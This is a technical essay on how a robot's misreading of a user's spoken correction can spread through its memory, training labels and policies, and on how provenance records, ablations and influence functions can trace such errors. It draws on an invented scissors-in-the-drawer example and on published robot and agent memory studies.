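Wrong demonstrations made up 23% of the data and led to failure rates of 75% and 90%. The simple formulas don't predict this. ACT trains with absolute error, so a 23% share of wrong labels should have left its movements unchanged. The share may have been higher for some positions of the cup, or small shifts may be enough to spoil this task. The π0.5 policy very consistently let go with its base joint at about 11 degrees instead of 15. In 17 of its 18 failures, the cup swayed and knocked the other one over. The policy succeeded at two of the 20 starting positions, so a short test at those two would have found nothing wrong.

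Li, Zhang and colleagues left out errors that average to zero, because further training on good data deals with those well. They ran each policy's trials in sequence, so changes in the equipment over time could have affected the results, but these probably don't explain differences this large. A similar experiment in simulation supports the result. In *REDIRECT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed 100 good demonstrations with 30 in which the gripper grasped, pushed or placed a cube 5 or 6 cm off target. Average success over three tasks rose from 68.2% to 90.3% after they replaced the flawed movements and briefly retrained the policy. The two papers share several authors and appear to share the ACT cup results, so neither independently confirms the other.

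The errors in both papers came from demonstrations, not from a language model's reading of a correction. Training works the same way in either case, because the policy receives only observations and actions. If GPT-4 repeated a misreading, the resulting errors would probably resemble those in the 30 bad cup demonstrations more than random errors that average to zero.

### Later ways to train on corrections

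Newer methods change what the language model has to decide, and therefore where a misreading can enter. In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), one network generates short instructions from recent camera images, and a second network, rather than a language model, turns them into movements. When the user says "move the sponge a little lower", those words replace the current instruction. They also become a training label for the first network, while the second stays unchanged.

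On three real two-armed tasks, such as packing a bag, this training raised success from 15% to 45%. Live corrections from a person without the extra training raised it to 50%, so the robot kept most of the benefit without live help. The stored data also includes the user's own words next to the images, so a person could check them later. The scope of a correction remains uncertain. If the user says "put them in the bottom drawer", the first network has to learn from images alone when to issue that instruction again, and it has the same problem with the full drawer as OLAF.

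Shi, Hu and colleagues also used a simpler method, discarding the stretch before each correction in the original demonstrations. They were concerned that a robot trained on everything would learn to make the mistakes first. The operator marked the corrections during recording by pressing one foot pedal for a new instruction and another for a correction. Discarding a stretch loses some information, but it can't introduce a wrong action.

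Labels can also be wrong about the size of a correction. "Move left" gives a direction but no distance, yet OLAF has to turn it into an exact action. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, note that such a label can also become outdated, because a step to the left of what the robot used to do may be too far left once the policy has improved. Their method, CLIC, treats each correction as a set of acceptable actions, roughly everything in the indicated direction, and trains the policy to stay within the sets that accumulate. They report that it handles noisy corrections much better than methods that aim for exact actions. This would reduce the effect of a misread distance, but a misread direction could still put the right action outside the set.

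*Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) maps the physical corrections a person makes with a hand-held controller to short commands, which then guide further training. This avoids guessing the movement from a sentence, but a person can nudge the robot to the left for as many reasons as they can say "No, not in there".

A misreading can also limit what later training can repair. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the language model first edits the list of features, and the robot then learns from demonstrations how much each feature matters. If the model has removed the distance to the bowl as irrelevant, the robot can't use that list to learn that the bowl itself matters, however many demonstrations show a person steering around it. Someone has to restore the feature before the demonstrations can correct the error.

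Some systems check whether an attempt succeeded before they train on it. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the human with a vision-language model that watches a simulated robot in a kitchen and names the next step, such as turning on a certain burner. They train the policy only on attempts that complete the task. Over 18 long tasks, the success rate without the coach rose from 47.4% to 59.3%. With the same amount of extra data, it reached 49.4% using human demonstrations and 51.9% using the robot's own successes.

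The coach was not reliable. When it gave instructions throughout without any retraining, success fell to 41.9%, and in a separate test, naming the wrong step was worse than keeping the original instruction. Training on the attempts that succeeded under its instructions still helped, which is good evidence that filtering can make a fallible interpreter useful for training. The filter works because the simulator can check whether the burner is on, but like the tests of skill code, it would not catch a misread preference. Tao, Zhang and colleagues also replace the coach's instructions with the original task instruction before training, so that the robot can later work without a coach. The training pairs therefore no longer contain the words that led to the behaviour.

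*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps more of this history. It takes its corrective labels from a simulator's exact geometry, not from language, and stores each with a record of its origin. A new version of the policy replaces the old one only if it passes a test on separate cases. For the scissors, that test would need to include a case in which the top drawer has room and the user wants them there. Without one, the retrained policy could pass and then collect the next round of attempts. OLAF can also run in several rounds, although Liu and colleagues' experiments stopped after the first.

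## How a stored error produces new copies of itself

A robot that retrains on its own attempts learns partly from behaviour that its earlier training shaped. The same happens with written memories if a language model regularly reads the robot's records and infers new rules from them. An error can then return in a new entry after someone deletes the old one.

### A month in the bottom drawer

In the invented household, the robot has stored "the user does not want scissors in the top drawer". The error could renew itself like this:

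1. Over the next month, the planner retrieves the entry ten times. Each time the robot puts the scissors in the bottom drawer, although the top drawer has room.
2. The robot logs each request, its actions and the outcome. Nobody objects, so all ten episodes count as successes.
3. At the end of the month, a language model reads the log to work out how the household likes things done.
4. It writes a new entry: "This household keeps its scissors in the bottom drawer."

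The user never had this habit. The robot made all ten placements, and the language model wrongly attributed them to the household. The new entry looks better supported than the old one because it rests on ten episodes instead of four words.

The ten placements are reuse, because the robot found the old entry and followed it. The entry in step 4 is an example of error reproduction, in which an error returns in a new entry inferred from behaviour that the old entry shaped. If someone deletes the old entry just before step 3, reuse stops, but the ten episodes remain in the log and can still produce the new entry. MEMO's merging step is different because it rewrites existing entries instead of inferring new ones from behaviour.

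Ten placements without a complaint are some evidence of what the user wants, but how much depends on how readily the user complains. Compare a user who wants the scissors in the bottom drawer with one who wants them in the top drawer and objects to each wrong placement with probability u. Ten placements without an objection favour the first user by a factor of

1 / (1 − u)¹⁰.

With u = 0.25 the factor is about 18, and with u = 0.02 it is about 1.2, which is almost no evidence. The placements add no evidence beyond the silence, because the robot would have made them in either household. But if the language model treated each placement as the household's own choice, and as twice as likely if the habit is real, it would calculate a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

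The log also lacks the episodes that could prove the rule wrong. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents, gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain request to a web service always fails. The agent never makes the request again, so it never finds out that it works. Similarly, a robot that avoids the top drawer never sees the user accept scissors there. One remedy in the survey is to make the agent cite specific episodes for each conclusion. This should prevent conclusions with no basis, but the robot could cite ten episodes to support its scissors habit, all of them caused by the misreading.

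### Keeping the episodes and discarding the rules

The term error reproduction comes from Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, who studied it in software agents. They split the chance that one round of inference stores a new flawed rule in this way into three factors:

P(exposed) × P(flawed | exposed) × P(stored | flawed and exposed)

A round is exposed if the agent had a flawed rule in its prompt during at least one of the episodes that the language model reads. Suppose a robot infers rules every night, half of the rounds are exposed, 40% of those produce a flawed rule, and the robot stores 90% of the flawed rules. The chance of storing a new flawed rule this way is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18 per night, and the chance of storing at least one in a week is about 75% if the nights are independent. The formula describes a single round and doesn't imply that the number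 of errors must grow. If any factor is zero, errors can't spread this way. The 40% may vary, since Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the same episodes can lead to quite different memories depending on their order and grouping.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's proposed design, Anti-Persistence, sets the last factor to zero. The agent keeps its raw episodes and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, it retrieves similar episodes and either reads them as they are or has a language model turn them into guidance. The guidance can be action patterns or an overall plan drawn from successes, or warnings drawn from failures. The agent chooses between these options based on what worked on similar tasks. Afterwards, it discards the guidance and keeps only the new episode.

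They tested this on household chores in a text-only simulation, a simulated web shop and text-based science tasks, with three language models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and separate test tasks measured its success while its memory was frozen. The final averages over the nine combinations of model and task were:

| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Episodes, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |
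| Episodes only | 53.5% |
| Inferred rules and summaries only | 49.0% |
| Episodes and inferred rules | 49.3% |

Agents that kept both episodes and rules did worse than agents with episodes alone in seven of the nine combinations. In a closer comparison, agents wrote guidance for the current task and then either discarded or stored it. With the model Llama-4-Scout, discarding the guidance raised success by 28.0 percentage points on the chores and 12.3 in the shop. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gains were 3.3 and 6.7 points. When Llama-4-Scout stored its guidance, it completed 26.7% of the chores, slightly fewer than the 29.3% it completed with no memory.

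These are good reasons to be wary of storing inferred rules, at least with weaker models, but they don't show that errors produced new copies of themselves. A bad rule can do all its damage through reuse, and discarding the rules prevents reuse as well as copying.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou looked for reproduction more directly. They recorded each new rule's parents, the stored rules that had been in the prompt during the episodes it came from. They flagged a rule if test tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they logged, rules with a flagged parent were flagged more often than other rules. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on the chores.

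This association has an obvious alternative explanation. If tasks that involve heating food are hard, a good rule about heating will appear in many failed tasks and be flagged. Rules inferred from those episodes will also be about heating, and they will be flagged for the same reason without having inherited any error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou make the general point that flags don't establish harm, because agents may retrieve some rules mainly on difficult tasks. They also lack the number of rules in each group and did not check the totals against the detailed logs, so even the size of the association is uncertain.

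Another test did use planted wrong rules. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for 30 tasks in simulated apps, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 40% of the tasks with the correct skills, 23% with no skills and 20% with the incorrect ones. The difference between no skills and incorrect skills is about one task, so the planted rules did little measurable harm. The test did not check whether the resulting episodes would lead to new wrong rules.

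Checking rules before storing them gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new skill for the web shop, the success rate of the agent that kept only inferred rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Another comparison system, AutoRefine, regularly deletes its lowest-scoring rules. It scores a rule by multiplying the success rate of the tasks that used it by the logarithm of one plus the number of uses. The scissors rule would have a perfect success rate, and its score would rise each time the robot followed it.

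Anti-Persistence would not fully solve the scissors problem either, because the ten bottom-drawer episodes would remain in memory and any temporary guidance would probably name the bottom drawer. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou acknowledge that raw episodes can carry errors forward. The original episode, with the words "No, not in there", would also remain, and a careful model might reconsider it. But the agent retrieves only five episodes by default, so if all eleven matched a new request equally well, it would have a 5 in 11 chance of retrieving the original.

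### Following one planted error through a conversation

Testing whether one error causes others requires planting an error and comparing what follows with an error-free version. Xiao, Wang and colleagues did this with chat assistants in *When Errors Become Memories* (2026). They built 144 conversations of 15 turns with a simulated user, divided equally among six kinds of information, such as preferences, plans and routines. At the third turn, they replaced the assistant's reply with either a correct version or one with a single wrong fact.

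The wrong fact could enter later turns through the assistant's memory, or through the user accepting it and basing the next question on it. Xiao and colleagues controlled these routes separately by choosing which version of the reply the memory received and which version the simulated user responded to. Each conversation ran four times, with the error entering through memory only, the question only, both, or neither. They kept only the conversations in which the wrong reply produced a wrong memory, which left 125 for Qwen2.5-7B and 120 for OLMo3-7B. The results therefore describe what happens after an error is in memory, and don't measure how often errors get there.

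The error's influence faded over the conversation. One turn after the error entered by both routes, it appeared in ordinary replies more often than in the clean version, by 58 percentage points with Qwen and 64 with OLMo. Eleven turns later, the differences were 4 and 7 points. Errors lasted longer in memory and in answers to direct questions about the fact, so an assistant could stop mentioning an error and still repeat it when asked. Similarly, a household might not hear about the scissors rule until someone next needs scissors.

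The decay is evidence that stored errors don't always grow, but it depended on the kind of memory. It occurred in the main experiment, where a language model rewrote the memory after every turn. When Xiao and colleagues instead kept each exchange as a separate entry, the error stayed in memory at a high rate over many turns. This result is compatible with the success of raw episodes in the Anti-Persistence study, because the two studies measured different things. A store of raw records keeps its errors along with everything else, but it can still be more useful overall than a store of summaries. Errors can also survive ordinary updates. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested an agent that handles both images and text, and found that 80% of planted distortions were still in memory at the end of the conversation and that 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the distorted record.

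How long an error lasted also depended on the kind of information. With Qwen, wrong preferences lasted longest, mainly because they stayed in memory. This would suggest that the scissors error could be especially persistent, but with OLMo wrong plans lasted longest, so the result may not apply to other models.

The runs in which the error entered only through the user's question come closest to a causal test of reproduction. Memory started clean in these runs, so any wrong entry that appeared later was new. The question's effect on memory was small compared with the effect of storing the error directly. The experiment had no separate step for inferring general rules from a long record, and in a robot, reproduction would be most likely at that step.

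Xiao and colleagues then repaired the conversations shortly before the third turn after the error, using Qwen and the rewritten memory:

| What they restored | Reduction in the remaining error |
|---|---|
| The conversation, including the previous reply | 27.5% |
| The memory | 70.2% |
| Both | 98.3% |

The first two reductions nearly add up to the third, so the two repairs seem to have removed largely separate parts of the problem. Both models are small, and the users were simulated. The researchers could also restore everything from a clean copy, whereas a household has no copy of what the robot would have remembered if it had understood the correction.

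Something similar to the second route can happen at home. After a few weeks the user knows where the robot puts the scissors and says, "Get me the scissors from the bottom drawer." The user is only saying where the scissors are, but a language model could easily store the sentence as a preference for keeping them there. Repairing the robot's memory wouldn't change what the user has learned to say.

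### Where the loop could close on a robot

*Experience is the Best Teacher* (Lan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that writes its own memory from its attempts. The robot has four legs and an arm, and the model GPT-4o plans its actions, judges from camera images whether they succeeded, and summarizes each completed task. The robot stores the summary in long-term memory and retrieves it when it meets a similar scene. For example, it failed to push a small candy with its gripper and used a sponge instead. When it later had to move a screw, it used a towel straight away. Across 12 kinds of task, memory raised success on the first attempt from 22% to 80%.

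This system has every part of the loop. A stored experience shapes the next plan, GPT-4o judges the result, and a new summary enters memory. Lan and colleagues did not insert a wrong entry or follow one over several rounds, so nobody knows whether errors reproduce on this robot. Two details of their experiments show how they might.

In the first case, the robot's own check was not good enough. The robot had to pick up a bowl with an apple inside, but it dropped the apple on the floor as it lifted the bowl. Because it had technically picked up the bowl, Lan and colleagues had a person judge the attempt a failure, the only time they did so. The robot learned from this feedback to take the apple out first. Without the feedback, GPT-4o might have accepted the attempt and stored "lift the bowl directly" as a successful experience. The robot could then have retrieved that experience for a box with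 an apple on top, dropped another apple, and stored that attempt as a success too.

The second is the published summary of the same task. In the log, the bowl is on a table "with no other objects nearby", but in the summary it is on a "cluttered table". The summary also gives "visual feedback and suggestions" as the reason for the change of approach, although in the log a human reported the failure. The robot later retrieved this summary when it had to pick up a milk carton. Neither mistake did any harm, but a reader of the summary can no longer tell that the lesson came from a person.

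*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) confirms that trained robot policies can follow a wrong memory. When the researchers replaced a policy's stored history with the history of an episode that had the opposite target, the policy moved towards the wrong target. This is reuse rather than reproduction, because the researchers supplied the wrong content directly. A policy called Mem-0 came closer to reproduction when, after a memory reset, it built its new reference point from what it observed after the fault. Emptying a memory may therefore not be enough if the robot refills it from a situation that the fault has already changed.

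When a misreading makes a robot's movement fail, the log records the failure, which is a protection that chat assistants lack. A robot can also check its stored map against the scene. *SPARK* (2026) describes a method that picks out doubtful parts of the map, sends the robot back to view them from new positions, and removes or replaces wrong entries. The method assumes that nothing in the scene has moved in the meantime. Neither check exposes a misread preference, because the log shows only tasks that were executed perfectly.

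The robot's own actions also affect how far it can trust its raw records. In the simulated homes of Wang and Srivastava, a robot using a simple list of the rooms where it had seen each object went to the right room first 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.0% and 77.0% for robots using memories that held only written summaries. But only the residents moved objects in those homes, so every sighting was evidence of what the residents did. In a home where the robot also tidies up, its sightings partly record its own choices. The robot could use the list to find the scissors in the bottom drawer and still be wrong about the user's preference.

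### When people stop correcting

An uncorrected placement is stronger evidence that the robot was right when u, the chance that a user objects to a mistake, is higher. Some methods for learning from corrections treat a missing correction as approval, which assumes that u is close to 1. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how people actually behave. Sixty participants each watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times and could push the arm whenever they thought it needed help. The robot's planned movement was right 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% of the time for the other half.

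People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the bad robot and to give unnecessary ones to the good robot. Silence was therefore least reliable as a sign of approval for the robot that made the most mistakes. The researchers had expected people to trust the good robot too much and miss corrections it needed.

The participants had reasons to keep correcting the robot, since they believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. But it followed a fixed script, so their corrections never improved its later attempts, which may have discouraged those with the bad robot. Pushing a robot's arm also takes more effort than saying a sentence. The study compared two groups and did not test whether the same person corrects less over several weeks.

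Two smaller observations suggest that attention fades with repetition. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes people using a coffee-making robot in a public setting. Among those who used it more than once, 42.8% disengaged, for instance by walking away or looking at their phones while it worked. The reported percentages would fit a group of only seven people. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), participants usually reacted less strongly to the last sorting error than to the first. Someone who is no longer surprised can still say "no", but a robot that watches for surprise or annoyance would get a weaker signal each time.

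If u falls from 0.25 to 0.02 as a user gets used to the robot, ten placements without a correction lose nearly all their value as evidence. A language model that reads only the log can't distinguish a satisfied user from one who has given up, so the false habit would appear better supported as the user lost interest.

People can also adapt by changing their habits. After a few months, the user may look for the scissors in the bottom drawer first and put them back there by hand. Because the user made these choices, they are better evidence for the rule than anything the robot did. The entry has now become partly true. If the robot asked, the user might well tell it to leave the scissors where they are, even though they would have preferred the top drawer all along.

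## Tracing bad behaviour back to one correction

After a few months, the robot could be putting the scissors in the bottom drawer because of the original entry, the habit a language model inferred from the log, the default in `put_away_scissors`, or a policy trained on the same mistake. All four go back to the correction "No, not in there" and produce the same behaviour, so to find the cause, an engineer needs a record of where each item came from and a way to test which items affect the robot.

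### What the robot has to record

An item's provenance is the record of which correction, interpretation and earlier entries produced it. For the scissors, an invented record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "No, not in there" |
| Speaker and time | Anna, 3 March, 18:42 |
| Task and scene | "Put the scissors in the top drawer"; gripper above the open drawer; photograph of the full drawer |
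| Interpreter | Name and version of the language model, and its prompt |
| Reading chosen | Never scissors in this drawer |
| Readings rejected | Drawer full today; nothing sharp in this drawer; another drawer, just this once |
| Entry 97 | "The user does not want scissors in the top drawer" |
| Scope | Scissors, every user, no end date |
| Retrievals | Ten, from 6 March to 2 April; bottom drawer each time |
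| Derived items | Ten logged episodes; entry 131, "This household keeps its scissors in the bottom drawer"; the function `put_away_scissors`; 15 training labels |

The photograph is the only evidence that the drawer was full. The robot has to save the rejected readings when it stores the entry, because it can't reliably reconstruct them later.

Suppose the robot uses the bottom drawer again in May. The log for that task shows that entry 131 was in the planner's prompt. Entry 131 links to ten episodes, all ten link to entry 97, and entry 97 links to Anna's four-word correction. Without these links, the search would stop at entry 131.

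*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for simulated household robots that keeps part of such a record. It stores actions, their outcomes and human corrections in order and never edits them. When at least two related corrections suggest a rule, for example that a knife and a spoon both belong in a drawer, the memory stores the rule with the identifiers of those corrections, so a person can trace the rule back to the events behind it. The memory starts empty in every episode, though, so the experiments did not test tracing over weeks or months.

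Links like these show which entries were in the prompt, but a planner's output may not depend on most of its prompt. The lists of parent rules in the Anti-Persistence study have the same limitation.

### Why the exact words have to survive

If a language model maintains the record by rewriting it, the details can disappear quickly. Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, measured this in software agents that operate websites. The agents sometimes tried an action that the system did not support, such as clearing a text field, and received an error message. One type of agent rewrote its whole memory at every step. The share of runs in which its memory still contained the feedback fell as follows:

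| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that kept the feedback | 100% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

Some of this forgetting may have been sensible, since an agent that has moved on to another page may no longer need the message. But it also seems to have made agents more likely to repeat rejected actions. After a first rejection, agents that rewrote their memory repeated the rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that could only add notes. They repeated it six or more times in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for agents that could only add notes.

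These were error messages within a single task, so the percentages don't predict how long a robot would keep a household's corrections. With better training examples, the rewriting agent's average success rate rose from 32.8% to 35.6%, close to the 36.9% of the agent that only added notes. Adding notes made the prompt longer, at about 7,400 tokens (short pieces of text) after 30 steps compared with 4,000 for the rewriting agent, but keeping the complete history would have taken 90,000.

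An add-only memory is not enough for tracing if the agent writes its notes in its own words, as Savadikar and colleagues' agent did. If a robot's first note about Anna's remark were "never put scissors in the top drawer", the memory would preserve the misreading but not the remark itself. An ordinary program should therefore save the transcript before the interpreter processes it. The transcript may still contain a speech recognition error, which only the audio could reveal.

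### Testing whether the entry causes the behaviour

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what difference it makes. For a written entry, it takes only a few steps:

1. Restore the instruction, the scene description and the other entries from the task that went wrong, and use the same version of the language model.
2. Have the planner write 20 plans with the entry in its prompt. The arm doesn't move, and the robot saves nothing to memory.
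3. Replace the entry with a neutral one of similar length and have the planner write 20 more.
4. Count how many plans in each group use the bottom drawer.

The neutral entry keeps the prompt about the same length, so length can't explain a difference. The repetitions are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the planner chooses the bottom drawer in 18 of 20 plans with the entry and 3 of 20 without it. If the entry had no effect, a difference this large in this direction would occur by chance about twice in a million tests. The entry clearly affects the choice of drawer in this scene, and it accounts for roughly 15 of the 18 plans. Comparing just one plan with the entry and one without would have been much less reliable. If the true rates were 90% and 15%, the two plans would show the expected contrast only about 77% of the time (0.9 × 0.85).

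The result does not show that the entry is wrong. The test could have given the same numbers if Anna had meant that scissors never go in the top drawer. The three plans that used the bottom drawer without the entry also need an explanation, although the planner may pick that drawer now and then anyway.

A test that shows no difference can also mislead. If entries 97 and 131 are both in the prompt, the planner may still choose the bottom drawer 18 times out of 20 when either is removed, because the other still directs it there. A tester who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible. It is safer to first remove every entry that the provenance record connects to the correction, then restore them one by one. If removing them all doesn't make the planner choose the bottom drawer less often, the cause may be in the skill code or the policy.

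Liang and colleagues ran a large ablation of this kind in simulation. They ran the same 800 tasks twice, once with the record that each task depended on and once with a neutral record of the same type and length in its place. Without the original record, GPT-5.4-mini's average success rate dropped from 36.6% to 15.2%. But in tasks where an earlier failure had shown, for instance, that a drawer was locked, success was 19.0% with the record and 20.5% without it. The model gained nothing from the record there, even though it was correct and in the prompt. An ablation can therefore also reveal an entry that the planner doesn't use.

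### Testing whether the entry is wrong

A contrasting task can show whether the robot has misread the correction. When the top drawer is empty, a planner that follows entry 97 still picks the bottom drawer for the scissors. The tester asks Anna where she would want the scissors in that situation. If she says the top drawer, the robot's rule doesn't match what she wants.

The planner only has to write a plan, so the test doesn't risk the robot putting a knife in the wrong drawer. More probes can show how far the error extends. If the planner also keeps pens and tape out of the empty top drawer, the misreading has probably become a broader rule. This contrast test also works for trained policies, because it depends on behaviour rather than readable text, but the policy has to act in a simulator or a carefully staged scene.

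In a read-back, the robot shows Anna the rule next to her original words. Unlike a question before storage, the audit version can also show what the entry has done since:

> On 3 March you said: "No, not in there."
> The robot stored: "The user does not want scissors in the top drawer."
> It has used this rule ten times.

Seeing the two sentences side by side makes it obvious that the robot added the word "scissors" and dropped any reference to that day. The photograph of the full drawer may also remind Anna why she spoke. Without it, after several months, she might judge the rule by what she is used to now.

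The robot should therefore ask Anna both whether this is what she meant at the time and whether it is what she wants now. She may answer no to the first and yes to the second because she has got used to the bottom drawer. The scissors can then stay there, but the 15 training labels still come from a misreading and may affect other objects.

### A wrong entry or a right entry badly used

The tests can be combined to separate a bad memory from a planner that uses a good memory badly:

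| Does the entry match what the user meant? | Does removing it change the behaviour? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The robot follows a misread entry |
| No | No | A copy of the error or something else causes the behaviour |
| Yes | Yes | The planner applies the entry to the wrong task or in the wrong way |
| Yes | No | The planner ignores the entry, or another item overrides it |

If the entry is right, a further test is to give the planner only that fact, without the rest of its memory. When Liang and colleagues did this, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 36.6% when the same information was part of a long history. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding or using the right record. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* similarly identifies too much information and trouble combining several memories as the two main bottlenecks for its simulated robots.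 If the planner still fails when given only the right fact, rewriting the entry won't help.

Liang and colleagues also sorted 400 failed GPT-5.4-mini episodes by cause, taking 100 from each of four task families:

- A memory-use error means that the robot's behaviour conflicts with earlier evidence. For example, it looks for a book where the book used to be.
- A contextual reasoning error means that the robot has the relevant history but doesn't draw the right conclusion from it.
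- An action error means that the robot has the right object and destination but gets the steps wrong, such as forgetting to open a container.

Memory-use errors accounted for 61.3% of the sampled failures. They were the most common type when the robot had to remember an object it had seen, keep track of an object that had moved, or apply a habit to a new object. Contextual reasoning errors were the most common type when an earlier action had failed. Action errors were uncommon in all four task families. Equal samples from each family make the families easy to compare, but they also mean that 61.3% isn't the share of memory-use errors among all of the model's failures.

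None of these failures came from a false entry, because GPT-5.4-mini received the complete and accurate history as text. Even the "memory-use errors" were cases where the model misused correct information. The scissors case would fit none of the three categories and would need a fourth, for a planner that correctly follows a wrong entry.

The benchmark also rewards the kind of generalization that went wrong with the scissors. In one example, earlier corrections put a key chain and a credit card in the same place, and the robot fails if it doesn't put a watch there too. As in DROC's stationery test, the designers had made sure the generalization was right.

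### Which training data shaped a policy

If Anna's correction was trained into a policy rather than stored as an entry in a prompt, the most direct ablation is to retrain the policy without its 15 labels and compare the two versions. This requires provenance records that identify those labels. It also requires several training runs for each version, because two runs on the same data can differ. If the labels can no longer be traced to the correction, or retraining is too expensive, data attribution can estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour.

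Influence functions are the method that most of the robot studies below use. The influence of a training example z on a behaviour f is

I(z, f) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

Here θ denotes the policy's weights, and ℓ(z, θ) is its error on the example z. The gradient, ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that describes how the gradient of the total training error changes with the weights, and so how strongly the data as a whole constrains them. The behaviour f can be any smooth measure, such as the log-probability of moving up when the arm is above an open drawer. A positive influence I(z, f) means that counting z slightly more heavily in training would increase f. Removing z from a set of n examples changes f by about −I(z, f)/n.

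For example, suppose a policy has a single weight, θ, which is a sideways movement in centimetres, with left as positive. It is trained on 45 labels for 2 cm to the left and 15 labels for 2 cm to the right, all 15 of which come from one misread correction. Minimising squared error sets θ to the average of the labels, which is 1.

If the error on a label a is ½(θ − a)², its slope is θ − a and H is 1. The influence of a label on θ is a − θ, which is −2 − 1 = −3 for a wrong label. The formula predicts that removing one wrong label moves θ by 3/60 = 0.05 cm to the left, and the true change is 0.051 cm. For removing all 15 wrong labels, it predicts 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 cm, but the true change is 1 cm because the remaining labels all have the value 2.

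The estimate is very accurate for one label but a quarter too low for the whole group. This is a serious limitation because one misreading can add a group of labels to the data.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, extended influence functions from single predictions to whole robot tasks. They run the trained policy several times and record each run as a success (R = 1) or a failure (R = −1). For every action in a run, they estimate how much each training demonstration made that action more likely. These estimates count in a demonstration's favour if the run succeeded and against it if the run failed. With m runs, the score of a demonstration d is

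score(d) = (1/m) × sum over runs of R × (total influence of d on the actions in that run),

apart from a factor for the length of the run. Demonstrations with low scores are candidates for removal.

One of their experiments resembles the problem with the full drawer. A real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls occurred more often in front of a white background. The policy learned to rely on the background, pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, and made the upper book fall. The method traced these failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of white. Retraining on the filtered data raised success from 44% to 84% over 25 attempts. A comparison method that looked for differences between successful and failed runs seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead.

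The method can also work without any successful runs. In another task, a hidden change in a bin's weight distribution made the policy's preferred strategy fail every time. After Agia and colleagues used the scores to choose the data, success rose to between 84% and 88%.

In the scissors case, a cleanup based on these scores would keep the wrong examples, because the robot counts every placement in the bottom drawer as a success. So a tester should leave out R and look only for the examples that made the placement more likely. Anna should judge whether the placement was wrong.

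Influence scores have other weaknesses. The mathematics assumes that training has reached a minimum of a smooth error function, which is only roughly true of large networks, and researchers approximate H because the full matrix would be enormous. Scores based on few runs are noisy. In simulation, the rankings settled after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Agia and colleagues also note that the calculation takes about as much computation as training the policy and doesn't account for interactions between demonstrations. They scored whole demonstrations, so their results don't show whether the method could pick out the labels from one spoken correction.

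*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the calculation to vision-language-action models with billions of weights and cut the computing time from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU hours. On six real-robot tasks, a policy trained on the two-thirds of the demonstrations selected by this method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the same model trained on all the demonstrations and 50% when trained on a random two-thirds. With 150 attempts per policy, the advantage over random selection is convincing, but the advantage over using all the data could be chance.

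*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate value for each demonstration's influence on every run, rather than only a single total. Two demonstrations with the same total may support different runs, or they may support the same ones, which makes one of them redundant. The method therefore favours demonstrations that add something to those already chosen. A tester would need the separate values to explain one misplaced pair of scissors rather than average performance.

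The estimates can be unstable. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) normalizes the gradients in a way that earlier researchers had found makes the estimates steadier. *DataMIL* (2025) instead uses datamodels, which predict a policy's performance from the data it trained on. This works on real robots but takes several times as much compute as training a policy on all the data.

All these methods aim to choose better training data, and the experiments mostly measure success after retraining. Improved success doesn't prove that every discarded demonstration was harmful. For a household robot, influence scores are therefore best used to shortlist suspicious examples. Retraining without those examples can then show whether they caused the behaviour.

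### Letting users inspect the record, and protecting it

Only Anna can say what she meant, so she needs to be able to read the record. A default in a function or a set of 15 labels has to be rewritten as a statement about behaviour that she can judge, such as "The robot will use the bottom drawer even when the top one is empty." The entries the robot uses most should come first, because few people would check 200 rules but many might check the top five.

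Liang and colleagues built an inspection tool that could serve as a model for such a display. Five experts used it to review simulated episodes before these entered the benchmark. The tool showed them the task, the camera image, each action with its result, and a timeline of every step, with the decisive step highlighted. The experts cited step numbers to support their judgements. Their review and automatic checks eliminated 143 candidate episodes and left 2,554.

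The highlight is probably the most useful part for a household, since it saves searching through 75 steps for one remark. But these reviewers were experts checking whether a history supported a known answer, while Anna would have to judge whether a general rule matches something she said in passing. Researchers could measure how well people do this by mixing a few misread rules into a list of correct ones and counting how many of the misread rules users catch, with and without the original words beside them.

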